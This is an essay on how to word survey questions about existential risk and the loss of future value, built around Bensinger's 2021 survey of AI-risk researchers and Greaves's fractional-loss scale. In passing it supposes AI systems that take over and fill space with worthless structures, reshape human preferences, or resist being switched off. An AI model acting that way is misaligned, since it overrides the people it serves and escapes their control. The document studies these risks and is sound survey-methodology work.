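# How to word survey questions about existential risk and the loss of future value

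## Why respondents read the same question about existential risk differently

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity's future or permanently and drastically spoils it. The odds can't be calculated from past cases, so people who want a number usually ask experts. Since at least 2016, researchers have asked machine-learning scientists and AI safety specialists for such probabilities, and the answers range from almost zero to almost one. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about what will happen, and part arises because two people with identical expectations can interpret the question differently and so give different probabilities.

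A small survey from May 2021 shows how this happens. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI. In both, he asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been", but he named a different cause in each. One, called the "safety-research question" here, attributed the loss to humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety. The other, the "intentions question", attributed it to AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Through contacts, he also reached researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible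 AI and the funder Open Philanthropy.

Forty-four people answered, about 38% of those Bensinger asked. The median answer was 0.2 to the safety-research question and 0.3 to the intentions question, and the means were about 0.3 and 0.4. Individual answers varied much more, with one respondent giving about 0.02 to both questions and another giving 0.98 and 0.96. Of the 27 people who stated an affiliation, the five from MIRI had a median of 0.8 on the safety-research question and the other 22 had a median of 0.1. Bensinger published these results on 1 June 2021, after inviting readers to guess them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*.

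Many respondents also left comments, several of them about the wording. One person, who answered 0.2 to both questions, found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing. The phrase could describe a great future, far better than the present but far short of what was possible, or it could mean that "we destroy the world". This respondent tried to choose a number between the answers for the two readings, and added that the probability would be higher on the "great future" reading and lower if only destroyed worlds counted. Someone who sees only the 0.2 can't recover the estimate for either reading.

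Three others said how far their answer to the intentions question depended on their reading of it:

- One gave 0.5 but thought 0.15 more accurate on a narrow reading. The broad reading took in futures that fall short only because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI.
- One gave 0.56, or 0.38 if the words meant literally what they said. The people who deploy an AI system may want something bad for the future, in which case a system that ignores them could do good.
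- One gave 0.96, or about 0.85 if a disaster brought on by developers who simply did not care failed to count as "unintended".

In each case the respondent's number changed, once by a factor of more than three, although their beliefs did not. Other respondents were unsure which two worlds to compare.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and fractional loss

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts as an existential catastrophe either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Bensinger deliberately echoed this language with the word "drastically", so his wording is vague in the same way.

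Extinction risk is a narrower idea than existential risk, and much easier to put into a question. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate, because everyone understands it. They also give an example where it is not adequate. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Most of the damage happened when the regime took control, long before the extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds cases that need not involve early extinction. After a nuclear war, the survivors might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. Or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth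 can support.

A respondent who wants to include such cases has to judge how much of the future's value each one destroys, and for that she needs a scale. Greaves supplies a natural one. She identifies the value of humanity's future with the amount that would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. From this one can define the fractional loss, L, of any outcome against a comparison world, meaning the future that serves as the standard (the best achievable one, for instance):

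L = (V_comparison − V_outcome) / (V_comparison − V_extinction)

Here each V is the value of a whole future, and V_extinction is the value of the one in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. If the comparison world has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0, a future worth 99.9 has a fractional loss of 0.001, a future worth 40 has a loss of 0.6, and extinction has a loss of 1. A future with so much suffering that its value is −50 has a loss of 1.5, meaning it is worse than extinction. Setting extinction at 0 is only a convenience. Adding 1,000 to every value would leave the fractions unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between values. Greaves likewise notes that her definition does not require a privileged zero.

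The scale assumes that immediate extinction would be worse than the comparison world, which not everyone accepts. Greaves mentions people who give strong priority to reducing suffering, and others who think the harm humanity does to animals outweighs the value of its own existence. For someone with such views, the denominator may be close to zero or even negative, and "what share of the value would be lost?" has no sensible answer. She suggests these people would need a different benchmark.

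### A small share of an astronomical amount

After Bensinger published his results, a reader named Linch Zhang reported that he had reread the question several times and still could not tell whether it meant a relative or an absolute loss. His example was a future 99.9% as good as it could have been. In relative terms, the loss is only one thousandth, so the future's value is not "drastically less". But if the future's potential value is close to infinite, a thousandth of it is also close to infinite, so in absolute terms the value does seem to be drastically less.

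Bostrom's figures show why this matters. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10^16 human lives of normal length. A thousandth of that is 10^13, or ten trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. The 10^16 figure is his most conservative estimate. His estimate that allows for space settlement and minds running on computers is 10^52 lives.

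On the absolute reading, nearly every future anyone can imagine is drastically worse than the best one, so a careful respondent should answer close to 1. Bensinger gave the example of distant galaxies, which are receding. By his understanding, every day of delay in settling the universe puts hundreds of thousands of stars permanently out of reach. If a one-day delay counts as a catastrophe, the question is of little use for telling optimists from pessimists.

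Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative loss. He thought this was clear from the word "overall", the echo of Bostrom's definition, and the title "Existential risk from AI", which every respondent could see. (How large the loss must be is a separate question; he would have counted 10%.) His is surely the better reading, but a specialist could understandably share Zhang's doubt. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe by the drastic destruction of potential, which sounds like a proportion, but he argues for its importance by counting lives. Someone who knows that literature well has seen loss measured both ways, often within a few pages.

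### Why silence is weak evidence

In his defence, Bensinger also said that none of the respondents had expressed this confusion, and neither had anyone who looked at his drafts. He conceded that a person could misunderstand the question without commenting. In the same discussion, one reader who had forecast the results wrote that he too had noticed an ambiguity in "drastically less", which might mean 5% less or 90% less. He decided that it made no difference to his forecasts and did not mention it until Zhang raised it.

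People often answer survey questions without checking what ambiguous terms mean. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) describes laboratory studies in which participants answered factual questions about invented scenarios, so that every answer was right or wrong by an official definition. For example, a participant might see a receipt for a floor lamp and have to say whether the household had bought furniture. In a web version of the task, participants could click to see the definition. Those who knew only that definitions were available clicked in 23% of the ambiguous cases. When the researchers told participants to request definitions to make sure they understood correctly, the figure rose to 83%. Clicking takes little effort and embarrasses nobody, so the gap suggests that most people did not suspect they needed help.

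In telephone interviews where the interviewer could not clarify anything, participants answered 28% of the ambiguous cases correctly. When interviewers could volunteer explanations in their own words, participants answered 87% correctly. Conrad and Schober think participants made these errors because people have little reason to doubt their own understanding of ordinary words. A respondent assumes that the researcher chose words she would understand, and if she misunderstands them, the consequences fall on the researcher.

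The person who drafts a question and the people who check it may each understand it slightly differently, even if they all approve the wording. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for common words, and estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinct meanings across the population. Participants were largely unaware of this and tended to believe, wrongly, that other people shared their own meanings.

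Bensinger's respondents were probably more alert than Conrad and Schober's participants, who answered questions about floor lamps. They were specialists, and many of them used a comment box that invited objections to the framing. But Conrad and Schober's participants could click to see an official definition, whereas Bensinger's respondents had clarifying notes that did not say how large a "drastic" loss was. They did not comment on the relative and absolute readings, which makes it a little more likely that they shared Bensinger's reading, but asking them directly would be better evidence.

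Some misreadings don't change a respondent's answer. In *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?*, a 2018 paper by Schober and colleagues, researchers interviewed 131 people about tobacco and then asked what they had taken expressions such as "smoking" to mean. Their interpretations varied a great deal. When respondents later saw a standard definition, 12% of them changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their life. In other cases, the different interpretation would not have affected the answer. Similarly, someone who expects the future either to go almost perfectly or to be almost worthless will give the same number whether "drastically" means 10% or 90%. The interpretation affects the answers of people who give substantial probability to outcomes in between, and a survey designer does not know in advance how many respondents do.

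### Disagreement about the world and disagreement about the question

Zhang suggested two ways to fix the question. Bensinger could have named a percentage and asked about "a drastic reduction (>X%) of the future's value", or he could have asked what fraction of the future's value respondents expected to be lost, instead of asking for a probability. Bensinger agreed that he would probably have used a stated percentage.

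Both repairs depend on treating probability as a degree of belief. Bostrom describes the relevant probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer should assign on the evidence now available. He gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. Survey respondents are not ideal observers, but their answers are also degrees of belief. A respondent who answers 0.2 is as confident that the catastrophe will happen as she would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of five. She is not making a claim about how often such catastrophes occur.

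An expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 20% chance of losing all of the future's value and an 80% chance of losing none of it, the expected fractional loss, written E[L], is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. E[L] is also 0.2 if humanity is certain to lose a fifth of the future's value.

A question that states a percentage instead sets the smallest fractional loss that counts as a catastrophe and asks for the probability of losing at least that much. With a threshold of 50%, the answer is 0.2 for the gamble just described and 0 for the certain loss of a fifth.

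Two invented respondents, Ruth and Tom, agree about what might happen and how likely it is. Both see a 10% chance of extinction, with a fractional loss of 1. Both also see a 30% chance of a good future that permanently misses out on 40% of the available value, and a 60% chance of no significant loss. Both then answer Bensinger's question. Ruth takes "drastically less" to mean that most of the value is gone, so she answers 0.1. Tom thinks a permanent shortfall of 40% is drastic enough, so he answers 0.4. Anyone who saw only the results would conclude that Tom is four times as worried as Ruth.

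In a different case, Ruth keeps her beliefs and Tom adopts her reading of the words, but he thinks that extinction has a probability of 40% and that otherwise all will be well. They again answer 0.1 and 0.4, but now they disagree about the world and could use evidence to argue about it.

| Question put to both | Same beliefs, different readings | Different beliefs, same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the future is "drastically less" valuable | Ruth 0.10, Tom 0.40 | Ruth 0.10, Tom 0.40 |
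| Probability of losing at least 50% of the value | Ruth 0.10, Tom 0.10 | Ruth 0.10, Tom 0.40 |
| Expected fraction of the value lost | Ruth 0.22, Tom 0.22 | Ruth 0.22, Tom 0.40 |

Nobody can tell the two stories apart with the original wording. Either of Zhang's fixes removes the spurious disagreement and still shows the real one, as long as Ruth and Tom also measure the loss against the same comparison world.

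Respondents often have real disagreements about existential risk, which better wording is unlikely to remove. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe), surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. One cluster regards AI as a tool that humans can control, and the other regards it as an agent that humans may be unable to control. On a five-point scale, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29 for the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The exact figures deserve little weight, because safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample and only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. But the statement is about how machines will behave, so defining "drastic" differently won't resolve the two groups'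 disagreement about it.

The example also shows roughly how much a difference in thresholds can explain. Ruth and Tom's answers differed by 0.3 in the first story because both put a probability of 0.3 on outcomes that Tom counts and Ruth does not. Two people with the same beliefs and the same comparison world can differ by no more than the probability they give to losses between their two thresholds. The medians for MIRI and for everyone else in Bensinger's survey differ by 0.7. Thresholds alone could explain that only if both groups put about 70% on losses between their thresholds, which is hard to believe. Most of the gap probably comes from different beliefs about the world. Wording is a much more plausible explanation for differences of 0.1 or 0.2, which are common in surveys like this one.

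### Who uses the numbers

These differences matter more when people other than the respondents use the answers. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) asked AI safety and governance researchers which scenarios they found most likely, partly to decide which ones deserved further study. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), policymakers and industry leaders, as well as researchers, use P(doom) to express their assessment of the risk, although the scenarios they include vary and may cover extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Economists also use such estimates in models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds illustrative scenarios to match experts' estimates, which range from 0% to almost 100%.

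Journalists also report these survey results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered a poll by AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, in which half the respondents put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The article also reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people already worried about existential risk. Other surveyors then adapt the question and compare their results with the earlier ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version to an audience at Harvard University and compared the audience's mean of 50.5% with the AI researchers' mean of 16.2%. The likely reasons the paper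 gives for the gap include the self-selected audience, a phrase added to the question, and a different answer format.

The most demanding use is in setting priorities, because the probability is multiplied by the size of the loss. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which is 10^16 lives multiplied by 10^−8. This calculation treats every existential catastrophe as the loss of everything. Suppose a funder did the same with Ruth's and Tom's answers from the first story. The funder would infer from Tom's 0.4 an expected loss of 40% of the future, nearly double the 22% that Tom actually expects. The funder would also infer a loss of 10% from Ruth's 0.1, less than half of what she expects, and would have no way of knowing that the two agree.

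## Say what the lost value is compared with

Naming a percentage removed the spurious disagreement between Ruth and Tom only because they both measured the loss against the same future. Bensinger's phrase "than it could have been" doesn't specify that future, so respondents might choose the best one imaginable, the best one humanity has a realistic chance of reaching, or the one they currently expect.

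Suppose a respondent thinks the future will be worth 100 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, where 0 is the value of immediate extinction. The future's expected value is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 25. If the future turns out to be worth 10, the loss is 90% of the best future's value, because (100 − 10) / 100 = 0.9, but 60% of the expected value, because (25 − 10) / 25 = 0.6.

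| How the future turns out | Probability | Loss against the best future (100) | Loss against the expected value (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 100 | 0.2 | 0% | −300% (a gain) |
| Worth 10 | 0.5 | 90% | 60% |
| Worth 0 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Probability-weighted average | | 75% | 0% |

If a survey asks her how likely humanity is to lose at least 90% of the future's value, she should answer 0.8 if she compares with the best future and 0.3 if she compares with the expected value. If the threshold is 50%, she should answer 0.8 either way. The choice of comparison can therefore change her answer a lot or not at all, depending on the threshold.

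The last row shows why a survey can't measure expected loss as a fraction of the respondent's own expected value. Gains and losses around an average always cancel, so both optimists and pessimists would have to answer 0.

Threshold questions can rank respondents in the wrong order when loss is measured against each respondent's own expected value. Suppose a more pessimistic respondent gives the same three outcomes probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.48. Her expected value is 7, so a future worth 10 is better than she expected, and only the worst outcome would lose her at least half of that value. She therefore puts the probability of losing at least 50% at 0.48, while the more optimistic respondent puts it at 0.8. If loss is measured against the best future instead, the pessimistic respondent answers 0.98 and the optimistic one still answers 0.8.

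The choice of comparison matters less to people who expect no middling outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, uses "Dichotomy" for the view that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or one specific, very high value. Someone who holds this view will count the same outcomes as catastrophes under both standards.

### Why extinction is the zero point

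The comparison world fixes one end of the scale, and the other end is the point that counts as losing everything, which for Greaves is immediate, painless extinction. Without such a point, percentages of value are meaningless, just as it is meaningless to call 20 °C twice as warm as 10 °C when the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water.

A second respondent might score the three futures in the example as 95, 5 and −5, with the same differences between them as in the first respondent's scores. If she calculates the middle future's loss as (95 − 5) / 95, she gets about 95% instead of 90%. If she divides by the distance between the best future and extinction, 95 − (−5) = 100, she gets 90% again. Because the benchmark is a painless extinction, it leaves out the suffering of the people who die, so a violent extinction has a fractional loss slightly above 1.

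Once both ends of the scale are fixed, a designer can define a fraction of value with a gamble, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* does. A future has 10% of the best future's value if a person would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a 10% chance of the best future with a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse to give up a modest but pleasant future for that gamble. By this definition, they value the modest future at more than 10%, whatever number they might have given offhand. A designer could use the gamble to check whether respondents' percentages match their preferences.

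The zero point is less secure if something else takes humanity's place. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) says it is more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if no intelligent life from Earth did.

Suppose aliens would in expectation use 80% of the resources that humanity would have used. The authors assume, for simplicity, that the two civilisations would otherwise split the contested resources evenly and use them equally well. If humanity's expected value is 25, on a scale where the best future is worth 100, humanity displaces alien value worth 25 × 0.8 / 2 = 10. Its own contribution then falls from 100 to 90 in the best future and from 25 to 15 in expectation. The expected loss against the best future rises from 75%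 to 83%, even though expectations about what humans will do haven't changed. Few respondents will do this calculation, so it is simpler to stipulate that nothing of value replaces us.

### Losses above 100%, and people who don't think extinction is bad

A future worse than extinction, with a value of −50, has a fractional loss of 3 when compared with the expected value of 25. Such outcomes can dominate an average. A 1% chance of a future with a fractional loss of 20 adds 0.2 to the expected fractional loss, as much as a 20% chance of extinction does, but it adds only 0.01 to the probability that the loss passes a threshold.

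Futures worse than extinction need not involve torture. Forethought considers an AI system that takes over and spreads worthless structures through space, displacing aliens who would have put the resources to good use. This is a large loss compared with a universe in which life on Earth simply died out, even if no one on Earth suffers. Respondents who have thought about such cases may want to answer above 100%, but words like "share" and "fraction" suggest that 100% is the maximum. Survey writers have to tell respondents either that they can go higher or that they should count everything worse than extinction as 100%.

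A loss of this size can also be brief. Greaves imagines a sadist who, in this century, creates and tortures more people than are expected to live after 2200. He then dies, and life returns to normal. The total loss could match that of extinction, so the phrase "the overall value of the future" covers this case, but adding the word "permanent" would exclude it. Greaves sees some reason to exclude it, since the catastrophes people actually worry about lower the value of the whole future.

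The scale doesn't work for some respondents, including those who give priority to reducing suffering, those who worry about harm to animals, and those who hold "person-affecting" views. Roughly, under these last views an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and it is unclear how bad it would be if future people never came to exist. Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, questions the common assumption that the long-term future has positive value on average.

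The formula gives absurd results for someone who thinks the comparison world is worse than extinction. If she values the comparison world at −10, a dictatorship at −40 and extinction at 0, the fractional loss is (−10 + 40) / (−10 − 0) = −3. The formula therefore counts the dictatorship as a gain, even though she thinks it is far worse than the comparison world. If she instead values the comparison world at just above zero, the loss is an enormous positive number.

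These respondents' views are still worth collecting. Greaves expects that many of them would regard a permanent, technologically enabled dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. If the harm humans do to animals is their reason for not thinking extinction is bad, she suggests a benchmark that counts only the intrinsic value of human lives. Researchers could first ask respondents whether immediate extinction would be much worse than the comparison world, and ask the fraction question only of those who say yes. The others could give probabilities for outcomes the survey describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates biological survival, the capacities of civilisation and people's meaningful influence in this way, without putting them on a common scale.

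### The best future, and whose values define it

"The best possible future" is too vague to use, because there may be no limit to what a respondent can imagine. Forethought uses the "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only one future in ten thousand would be better. This standard is realistic in that it has a definite, though tiny, probability, but it is still demanding.

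The best feasible future is a demanding standard of comparison. As an illustration, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* supposes an 80% chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and that a future in which it does so is worth, on average, 10% of the best feasible one. Someone with these beliefs who is asked for the chance of a near-total loss this century answers 20%. If she is asked for the chance that humanity will lose more than half of the best feasible future's value, she has to answer at least 84% (leaving aside later catastrophes and futures worse than extinction). At most a fifth of the futures that avoid a near-total loss can be worth half the best or more, since a fifth of them at exactly 50% would already account for the whole average of 10%. The other four fifths have a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and adding the 0.2 chance of a near-total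 loss gives 0.84.

In a toy model of how a surviving civilisation could miss so much value, Forethought treats the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A future at the 75th percentile then scores about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. The first looks like a success by ordinary standards, but it has only 7% of the second one's value. The model is crude, and its results depend on the assumption that failing on one factor spoils the others. Still, anyone who thinks about value in this way will give a high estimate of the lost value if a question uses the best future as its standard.

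Respondents' answers can differ even more if they disagree about how much the size of a civilisation matters. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people at any one time, with little suffering, no war and a restored natural world. A respondent who cares mostly about people being free to live as they wish may judge this nearly as good as the future could get. Another may think that value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. On that view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If both respondents are certain that common-sense utopia will come about, and both understand the question in the same way, the first gives a probability of 0 for losing at least half of the value and the second gives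 1, because their values differ.

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a user of this scale conceded that it can mislead. He wrote, in effect, that our own world without the harm and pain could have a hundred-thousandth of the best future's value, though that fraction makes it sound barren. A survey report that says experts expect humanity to lose 99% of its potential should therefore explain that this can include futures most people would be delighted to live in.

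Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about, but they don't say who "we" are. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that such definitions look neutral but let researchers bring in their own ethics unnoticed. They find Bostrom's definition more open about its assumptions, because he ties a desirable future to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. But by that standard, a billion years of sustainable and equal life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category. They recommend studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

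Their objection is a strong reason to ask about extinction on its own, but the wider question can still be useful. The designer can ask respondents to use their own values, so that each answer combines a forecast with an ethical view. Or the designer can stipulate a standard, such as the number of flourishing lives, which makes answers easier to compare but may measure something the respondent doesn't care about. Using respondents' own values seems the better default for a survey of what experts fear. It would help to add a separate question about what share of the best feasible future's value a common-sense utopia would have, because the answers would show how much of the spread in responses comes from ethics.

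Even "your own values" can be read in more than one way. One of Bensinger's respondents asked whether what people "wanted" meant their present values or the values they would hold after reflection. Another included in their answer cases in which AI systems shape human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. People in such a world would be content, but people whose reflection had gone slightly differently would dislike it.

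### Losing value and losing expected value

Even if a question uses the right comparison world, it can be unclear about what the catastrophe takes away. Greaves distinguishes two definitions. Under the first, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the actual value of humanity's future. Nobody can then be certain at the time that one has happened, because a dictatorship that looks permanent may still collapse. The definition also covers trivial acts that have terrible effects much later. If helping a stranger across the road changes which people are later born, and one of them founds a permanent dictatorship, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange, though not clearly wrong.

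By the second definition, the event takes away expected value. Greaves first writes it like this, with the notation slightly simplified:

E[V] − E[V | C] > α (E[V] − E[V | X])

V is the value of the future, C is the event, and X is immediate, painless extinction. The vertical bar means "given that", and α is the fraction that counts as large. The left side is the expected value lost if we suppose that C happens, and the bracket on the right is all the value there is to lose. In the first example, supposing that the future will be worth 10 removes 15 of the 25 units, so the condition holds for any α below 0.6.

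Greaves then finds a fault in her formula, using a case called "secret lock-in". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it. The regime's AI technology has made its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Later, everyone finds out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people had given the regime a 90% chance of falling, which would lead to a future worth 50, and a 10% chance of being permanent, with a future worth 2. Their expected value was 45.2, and the discovery reduces it to 2. By the formula, the discovery is an existential catastrophe because it destroys 96% of the expected value. But the discovery changed only what people knew, and the catastrophe had already happened when the regime took over.

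To fix this, Greaves replaces "given that C happens" with "if C were to happen", which is called counterfactual imaging. For each way the world might be, we ask what would happen if C occurred and everything it doesn't affect stayed the same. If the regime is fragile, a convincing report that it is permanent would be wrong and would not make it permanent. The probability of lock-in therefore stays at 10%, the expected value stays at 45.2, and the discovery no longer counts as a loss. Her preferred definition is the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value, with imaging used to determine what an event causes.

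Surveys can run into the same problem with near misses. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a surviving future has 19% of the best feasible value. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and a surviving future has 1% of that value. People who learn that a catastrophe would have happened if somebody had not prevented it should become 95% confident that the world is badly run, and the expected value of survival falls from 10% to 1.9%. A respondent asked how much worse the future looks, given a narrowly averted AI disaster, could correctly reply "about 80%" even though the averted disaster did no damage. If the designer wants to know about damage, the question should ask how much worse the event would *make* the future.

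Actual value is simpler for a question about how the future as a whole will turn out. The respondent expresses her uncertainty in her probability and does not have to decide which event did the harm. Using actual value also avoids double counting. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that, under their expected-value definition, a single dictatorship can involve two existential catastrophes, one when it takes power and another when the last hope of escape disappears.

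However, asking whether the best future will still be *possible* would be a mistake. Greaves imagines a dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future remains possible, so by that test humanity has lost nothing. If the question is about the value humanity actually achieves, the same dictatorship has about a 99% chance of causing a severe loss.

### What "as a result of" adds

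Bensinger asked only about shortfalls in the future's value "as a result of" a named cause. This wording implies a comparison with a world in which that cause is absent. For the safety-research question, he described that world in a note as being as similar to ours as possible, except that civilisation made a huge effort on technical AI safety. He suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, running as emulated brains on computers, who work together for 200 subjective years before anyone builds human-level AI. He ruled out a comparison with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

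The size of the loss can depend heavily on the comparison. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, the world with the safety effort reaches 60, and our world reaches 45. The loss is then 55% compared with the best future, but only 25% compared with the safety-effort world.

Respondents still imagined different comparison worlds. One thought that a world making such an effort would also put far more into governance and ethics, and was unsure how to treat that. Another inferred that a civilisation able to pause for so long would have enough slack to remove most of the risk anyway. A third thought the effort might also solve coordination failures, which could make nuclear war and climate change part of the question. All three were trying to hold everything else equal, as the note asked, but it is hard to imagine so large a change without imagining others.

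Respondents also disagreed about what counted as technical research. One answered 0.2 to the safety-research question and 0.5 to the intentions question, and explained that the gap came from leaving out work on deploying AI systems. Another included failures to apply the research, and answered 0.68 and 0.63. A third answered 0.15, assuming that the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever was building the AI, who might ignore it. This person's answer would be about 0.3 if the same careful researchers built the system themselves.

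Bensinger's note did not describe a comparison world for the intentions question. One respondent, who answered 0.8, asked whether to compare a world where AI systems do what their deployers want with the default or with a world that makes a serious effort at alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals). Respondents who gave a second number for another reading of that question changed their answer by 0.11 to 0.35.

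Readers also shouldn't add up the answers to questions about separate causes, or expect the total to equal the overall risk. One respondent answered 0.2 to the safety-research question and 0.9 to the intentions question, because enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Suppose a catastrophe can be avoided only with both good research and good regulation, and the world has neither. Improving only one would not have prevented it. If "as a result of" means that fixing the named cause would have been enough, the catastrophe results from neither failure. Under the same definition, if either remedy would have been enough, it results from both.

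Clarke and colleagues asked a broader question in their 2021 survey. They counted catastrophes that humanity could have avoided if it had developed, deployed or governed AI differently. That removes the argument about what "technical" means, but a high answer no longer indicates which remedy would help. A question can also impose a condition without naming a cause. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to a question that AI researchers had answered without it. A condition like this changes which futures respondents should consider, so their answers are not estimates of the risk in the world as it is.

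### Three comparison clauses

A designer could put one of these clauses in front of a threshold or a request for a fraction:

- **"Compared with the best future humanity could realistically achieve, judged by your own values, where immediate and painless extinction with nothing taking our place is a loss of 100% …"** This suits questions about existential risk as a whole, especially if a note explains "realistically" with the one-in-ten-thousand standard. It leaves out how good the future is in absolute terms, so a small utopia and a grim dictatorship can both appear as losses of more than 99%.
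- **"Compared with how the future would go if the world made the following effort, with everything else as similar as possible …"** This suits questions about a particular remedy, and the designer has to describe the effort, including who would use its results. It leaves out every loss that the effort would not prevent.
- **"Compared with the average value you now expect the future to have, how much would this event itself take away?"** This works only for named events. It leaves out whatever the respondent has already written off. Take an event that would reduce the future's value from 100 to 10. Someone who thought it had a 5% chance of happening would report a loss of about 90%, and someone who was already 95% sure of it would report 31%.

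## Set the size of loss that counts

A respondent who knows which future to compare with must still decide how much of its value humanity has to lose before the loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Writers on the subject have put this threshold anywhere from 10% to about 90%, and most have left it vague on purpose.

### How much is "drastic"?

Bostrom gives no percentage for the loss, but his classification implies a high one. He lists four kinds of existential catastrophe: humanity dies out, survives without ever reaching technological maturity, reaches maturity in a badly flawed form, or reaches it without such flaws but later ruins its prospects. In the flawed case, humanity realises only a "small fraction" of the value it could have achieved. A mature civilisation that permanently missed 40% of the achievable value would fit none of these descriptions, so if the list is complete,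 a 40% loss is not an existential catastrophe.

Toby Ord comes closer to giving a number. In *The Precipice* (2020), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he includes nearly complete destruction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves room for some very minor kinds of flourishing. He leaves the thresholds vague, but adds that a catastrophe is existential only if it destroys most of that potential and "very little remains". "Most" means more than 50%, but "very little remains" suggests a loss of 90% or more. Ord requires both, so the higher number applies.

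Greaves's formula needs a value for α, the fraction of expected value that an event must destroy to qualify. She says α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She considers some vagueness desirable because the concept itself is vague. That is fair for a definition that philosophers apply case by case, but survey respondents would each choose their own threshold and report a probability without saying which threshold they used.

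Bensinger counted much smaller losses. He wrote that losing one galaxy is not an existential catastrophe, because a galaxy is such a small portion of what humanity could reach, but that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies clearly is. He thought a 10% loss fitted Bostrom's earlier phrase "drastically curtail". He considered a 0.1% loss very bad, but not quite existential.

Zhang used Bostrom's work to find a lower limit on the threshold. Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. A century's delay therefore loses less than a ten-millionth of the future's value. Bostrom contrasts such delays with existential catastrophes, so a loss of that size presumably doesn't count as one. This rules out thresholds below 0.00001% but doesn't help choose between 10% and 90%.

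### Does a 40% loss belong with 90% or with 0.4%?

Another reader told Bensinger that most people would take "drastically curtails" to mean destroying the vast majority of humanity's potential, leaving perhaps 10% or less of the expected value. This reader would have called a 10% loss a "non-existential trajectory change".

Bensinger found it odd not to count losing 40% of the future's value as an existential catastrophe. He had much more often wanted a clear line between losing 40% and losing 0.4% than between losing 90% and losing 40%. He sometimes wanted to separate disasters that kill 90% of people from those that kill 40%, because the larger ones seem much more likely to lead to extinction or permanent collapse. But he saw no similar jump between losing 40% and losing 90% of future value, either in the practical consequences or in the kinds of event that would cause the loss.

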